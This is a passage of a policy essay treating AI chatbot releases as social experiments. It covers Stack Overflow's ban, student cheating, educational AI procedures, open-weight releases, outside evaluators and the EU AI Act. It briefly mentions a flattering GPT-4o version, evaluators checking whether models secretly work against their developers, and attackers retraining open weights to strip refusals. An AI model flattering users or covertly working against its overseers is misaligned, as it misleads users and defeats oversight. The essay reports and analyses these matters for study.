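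The second case began within days of ChatGPT's launch. By 5 December 2022, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its administrators said that too many of these answers were wrong, that they typically looked good, and that they were very easy to produce. OpenAI had listed the first two problems in its announcement. The site discovered the effect of the third, as volunteers checking each answer could not keep up with people who could generate one in seconds.

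Teachers had a similar experience. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued in 2023 that OpenAI seemed to have overlooked students and teachers when considering whom the release would affect. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, students were handing in its text as their own work. Two months after the launch, OpenAI released a detector for such text but warned that it was not fully reliable. On a difficult set of English samples, it caught 26 per cent of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human ones. At those rates, if students wrote 80 of a teacher's 100 essays themselves and generated the other 20, the detector would flag about five generated essays and seven honest ones, so most of the flagged students would be innocent.

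Here outsiders made the observation and did most of the adjusting. Stack Overflow wrote a new rule and had to enforce it, and teachers changed their assignments or banned the tool. They had not agreed to test anything, and the benefits of ChatGPT went largely to other people. It is also doubtful whether OpenAI can call the students' behaviour much of a surprise. As Raicu points out, no organisation can foresee every misuse, but this one was fairly obvious, and OpenAI could have consulted teachers before the launch. Van de Poel's first condition, to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, requires such consultation.

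### From conditions to procedures

Van de Poel has since helped to adapt his sixteen conditions to AI, though only for education. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turns them into four procedures that researchers and research ethics committees can follow. The demands depend on how much the teacher still controls, on a scale of automation from level 1 to level 6. At level 2 the software gives information to a teacher who stays in charge, while at level 6 it handles every task itself.

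The first procedure is gradual testing. Researchers start with prototypes in a small, controlled setting, move on to a field experiment, and then repeat it with a representative sample. Dekker and colleagues recommend these stages at the lower levels and would require them from level 4, where teachers begin to hand over oversight.

The second procedure is to look for side effects as well as the intended benefits. At lower levels, pupils and teachers only need an easy way to report problems, but from level 4 researchers have to ask about them. This is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement in 2022, which relied on users to report problems. That arrangement can miss side effects, because a student who is glad she didn't have to write an essay has no reason to report that she learned nothing from the assignment.

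Under the third procedure, researchers explain why they expect the software to work and register their design, responsibilities and stopping rules before they begin. This partly restores the duty to register studies, which van de Poel had left out when he adapted the medical codes. The fourth procedure is democratic oversight. An advisory council of students and professionals can follow a low-risk study. Riskier studies may go to a public committee, and level 6 studies must. This procedure is modelled on American biosafety, where local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings.

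Nobody has yet tested these procedures in practice, and they are meant for planned studies. General chatbots were already in widespread use among pupils before careful trials began. Dekker and colleagues accept that this may happen, and argue that late trials are still worthwhile because schools can demand the evidence before they buy or endorse a product. That would protect pupils from a school's bad purchase but do little about the chatbots they use at home, where no teacher supervises them and where the reasoning behind the scale would call for the strictest testing.

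### Stopping

The GPT-4o case shows that a company can undo a release when the model runs on its own computers. It can replace the model for everyone at once, which a maker of sunscreen or herbicide can't do with a product already in people's homes. Mollen doubts that early warnings will lead to better models, because developers can't redesign a language model to remove one fault as they might redesign a toaster. That doubt is fair for organisations that only pay for access and can't control the model, but it is too strong for the developer, which can often fix a bad update by going back to an earlier version.

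When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters, anyone can run and modify the model. When OpenAI published models this way, it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain them to remove their refusals or to cause harm, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Such a release fails van de Poel's condition that the people in charge must be able to stop the experiment. The developer also cannot expand the release in controlled steps, because anyone can copy the files. However, outsiders can study the model without the developer's permission, which answers part of Mollen's complaint that companies keep their knowledge to themselves. Because a developer cannot withdraw published weights, it has to do most of its testing before release, while a company that hosts its model can leave somewhat more testing until afterward.

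Even with hosted models, a company has limited power to stop the experiment. OpenAI can withdraw one version of ChatGPT, but no single company can withdraw all chatbots, and a teacher who has redesigned her exams because of them won't change back when one product disappears. Public institutions may make stopping harder. Mollen warns that when they test a company's system and build it into their work, the trial itself can lead to lock-in.

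### Who watches the experiment

Until recently, outside researchers mostly assessed finished models at the companies' invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and the access is meant to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors.

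Some safety researchers found OpenAI's programme much narrower than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

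Evaluators may also be unable to publish their evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race. METR could disclose that there were redactions, but readers still have to take the central findings largely on trust. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

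For the public, what the assessors study matters more than how many messages they can read. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will examine the company's largest training run of one kind. This work is valuable and helps meet the condition that developers learn what they can before exposing anyone, but it doesn't monitor the experiment on society. An assessor who finds nothing wrong in training could still learn nothing about how ChatGPT affects a lonely teenager or a volunteer-run website.

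The gap is evident in what is known about vulnerable users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, had conversations in any given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress without it, and some may have found help there. To find out what effect it had, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and didn't use the chatbot, which would require data that OpenAI holds. The company can try to protect the people it detects, in line with van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people, but without such a comparison nobody, including OpenAI, can tell whether using ChatGPT leaves them better or worse off.

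### Who agreed to it

People who use a chatbot have agreed to something and can stop, but they may not have understood the risks well. Raicu complained that OpenAI's announcement opened with what ChatGPT could do and put its limitations far down the page, below several invitations to try it. People who never signed up, such as the teachers and the readers of Stack Overflow, are in a worse position because they have nothing to withdraw from. For them, van de Poel's framework relies on approval by democratically legitimate bodies and on their having some influence over how the experiment proceeds.

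No such body approved the launch of ChatGPT. More recently, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives outsiders a role in assessing the companies, but it is not public approval of a release.

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act set rules much like van de Poel's conditions. They cover tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. According to Mollen's summary, testers must obtain informed consent, give vulnerable people additional protection, and delete the personal data of anyone who withdraws. They must also settle who is responsible for what and submit a plan to the authorities with the test's goals and duration.

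These rules apply to temporary tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. They don't cover the ordinary release of a chatbot, because a company that offers its chatbot to everyone is supplying a product. Once a high-risk system is on the market, the Act requires the provider to monitor it, report serious malfunctions, and correct or withdraw it if necessary. But the provider no longer needs consent from the people exposed, so a firm that had to get signed consent from 200 people in a trial could release the same system to millions a month later without asking for theirs.

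Medicine has the same asymmetry, but it is justified there because patients in a trial consent to unknown risks, and a regulator then examines the results before anyone may sell the drug. Dekker and colleagues point out that educational AI has no agency comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration, although they think the AI Act could lead to a similar barrier. Without such a barrier, a company can release a model to the whole public after a small trial, based on its own judgement of the results, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.
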